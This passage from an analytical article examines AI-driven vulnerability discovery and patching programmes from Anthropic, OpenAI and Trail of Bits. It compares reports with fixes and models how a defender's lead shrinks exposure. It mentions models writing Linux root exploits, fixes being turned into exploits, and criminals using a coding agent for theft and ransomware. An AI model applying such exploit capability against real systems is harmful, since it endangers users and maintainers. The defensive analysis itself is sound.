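The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms explain little of the drop. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says human review is what limits the pace. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or problems that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic also lacks the capacity to report everything it and the firms have confirmed. The other 3,225 reports went out without review and may include false positives.

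The counts stop before installation. A fix that maintainers have released may be on very few of the machines that need it.

### Reports have outpaced repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them (6%), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing repairs were already overworked.

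The first reason no longer applies to those reports. Even if all 629 fixes made by November were for flaws reported by May, 967 of the May flaws would still have been open well past 90 days. The true figure could differ somewhat, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent out about 650 new reports a month and maintainers fixed about 100. The number of open reports roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic stopped sending new ones. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched.

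The flaws were in the software before Claude found them, and attackers with a similar model could find them too, so a growing number of reports doesn't mean that the programme does harm. Each fix leaves defenders better off than they would have been, provided that nobody steals the list of open flaws and that users install the fix.

Outsiders have found it hard to check these figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this by listing a digital fingerprint of the report on each flaw, which anyone can later check against the published report. The security company VulnCheck examined some of the published entries and found one flaw that another firm, AISLE, had discovered and fixed well before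 Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also noted that Anthropic had admitted Claude overestimated how severe its findings were.

### Companies that fix their own code

Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They patched flaws faster than maintainers of free software do, which Anthropic attributes mostly to the customers' owning the code. A company can assign its own staff to fix its product, whereas maintainers have to deal with reports from strangers. Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws, so many may have been minor.

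Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. Anthropic did not report how many of these flaws were fixed, but it did report that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Firefox is the best-documented case. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity flaws, all previously unknown. OpenAI sent them to Mozilla with suggested fixes. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Mozilla has begun distributing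 updates.

The 81 new flaws show that the earlier repairs had not made Firefox safe from a stronger model. Some of the flaws may have been in newly written code, but the weaker models had probably missed others. Defenders who repair everything today's model can find are therefore ready for attackers who have it, but they may have to start again when the next model arrives.

Firefox also provides some evidence that an early repair can block an attack. Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mozilla patched a flaw researchers had found with GPT-5.5 two days before the 2026 contest in Berlin, and that five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn. Most likely, several contestants had independently prepared attacks on the same flaw. If criminals also tend to find the flaws that defenders'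 models find, each repair is more likely to stop an attack.

### What OpenAI sent to Linux

The system built around GPT-6 Cyber also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It wrote exploits for 948 of them, and each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. With the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had written 166 such exploits, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

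OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the system wrote patches for all 948 exploitable flaws and that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it, so the description of the flaws as patched in Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, does not show that users are protected. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, after human researchers had reviewed them. About a third of the flaws were already being discussed in public, so some of those outside the 304 may not have needed a new report. OpenAI describes the maintainers as moving quickly.

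### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help maintainers fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that "discovery alone does not protect users". An engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on each project, checks what the model has found and writes patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 51 public reports at the launch, and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix. Several projects take reports privately, so the total number of reports was higher.

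By early November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472. So 23% of the issues had a fix in the project's code, almost twice the share in Anthropic's programme.

The difference suggests that sending a patch with the report helps. But projects apply to join Patch the Planet, so they may have more time for repairs than the average project that hears from Anthropic. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches they received, and the rest were awaiting a decision. The larger delay came earlier, since 1,376 issues had no patch.

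### What a six-month lead is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders use a new model to find 1,000 serious flaws. Attackers need six months to get an equally good model, and maintainers fix 60 flaws a month. When the attackers catch up, maintainers will have fixed 360 flaws and 640 will still be open. The table shows how many would be open with other leads and repair rates:

| Lead | 30 repairs a month | 60 repairs a month | 120 repairs a month |
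|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 910 | 820 | 640 |
| 6 months | 820 | 640 | 280 |
| 12 months | 640 | 280 | 0 |

Doubling either the lead or the repair rate leaves 280 flaws open on the day attackers catch up. After that day the repair rate matters more, because maintainers who fix 60 flaws a month need almost five months to clear those 280, while those who fix 120 need a little over two. If exposure is the sum of the months each flaw stays open after attackers catch up, the original example gives about 3,400 flaw-months. Doubling the lead cuts that to about 650, and doubling the repair rate cuts it to about 330.

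Defenders also have more control over the repair rate than over the lead, which depends mostly on rival developers. Those developers can move faster than expected. Anthropic first estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but within a month Axios questioned that estimate in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

The order of repairs matters too. Suppose the 1,000 flaws are spread evenly over 100 products, and any one flaw is enough to break into the product that has it. If maintainers spread their 360 repairs evenly, every product still has six or seven open flaws, and an intruder can break into every product. If they finish one product before starting the next, 36 products have none of the known flaws left. Real flaws differ in severity, and attackers may find new ones, but the example shows why a count of repairs can overstate how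 much safer people are.

### Attackers have been using AI too

Attackers are already using models less capable than the best ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. The Chinese-linked espionage campaign and the first ransomware operation run entirely by a model followed. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that attackers were using AI to write exploits for newly disclosed flaws, which left defenders less time to respond.

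These cases show that attackers use AI, but they can't show how many extra break-ins it has caused. Joshua Saxe, who wants wider access for defenders, saw no surge. The Hacker News noted that finding and exploiting flaws with AI still required a lot of human expertise.

Faster exploits create a problem for early access, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Before the fix is published, perhaps only Anthropic and the maintainers know about the flaw in the booking company's image library. Afterwards, anyone can study the corrected code, even if the company hasn't installed it. Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed that an open model can already turn a fix into an exploit before users receive the fix.

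A fix can therefore make users who are slow to install it less safe for a time. WannaCry hit English hospitals about two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. A browser that updates itself may install a fix within days, but a hospital that can't restart its systems may take months. Publishing the fix still seems right, because leaving the flaw alone would only postpone the danger until attackers' own models found it. But the same six-month lead also has to cover the time users need to install the fix.

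Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster. It also recommends protections that work even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor authentication and safer default settings.

### Volunteers and the cost of repairs

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says maintainers are under more stress than ever, partly because of AI-generated reports, and supports Glasswing as a way to give them better tools. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes Linux maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed".

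Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) relays a report that links the surge in CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, to AI models analysing the code. But the Linux team records a CVE for almost any bug fix that might affect security, normally only once the fix exists. The record number therefore reflects a great many fixes as well as a heavy workload.

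Better reports would save maintainers some of this work. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI-generated reports usually identified a real bug but misunderstood the project's security model. Other maintainers praised Trail of Bits' reports as accurate and easy to reproduce, although the firm chose which comments to publish. Even good reports take time to review, and one maintainer expected to need a while to get through them all.

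Money would help as well. Of the $4 million that Anthropic donated in April, $2.5 million went to two Linux Foundation projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the donation would pay for 20 engineers for a year. To clear the reports open in November, each would have to close about 220, or nearly one every working day. Anthropic also promised $100 million in usage credits, but credits pay for running a model and can't pay volunteers to review the patches it writes.

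AI could write more of the patches. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool has scanned 30,000 code repositories and that more than 500,000 of its findings have been fixed. Software determined automatically which findings had been fixed, and the total isn't limited to serious flaws, so it can't be compared with the few hundred fixes that maintainers have accepted in the other programmes.

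AI-written patches also need checking. The Hacker News cites research in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed to repair a flaw completely or added a new one. A bad patch to a widely used library could break thousands of websites, so maintainers have good reason to review each one first. Developers could reduce maintainers' workload by scanning a new project only after finding someone to write and test its patches, as Patch the Planet does when it assigns an engineer for a week. They would find fewer flaws but would probably get a larger share of them fixed before attackers caught up.
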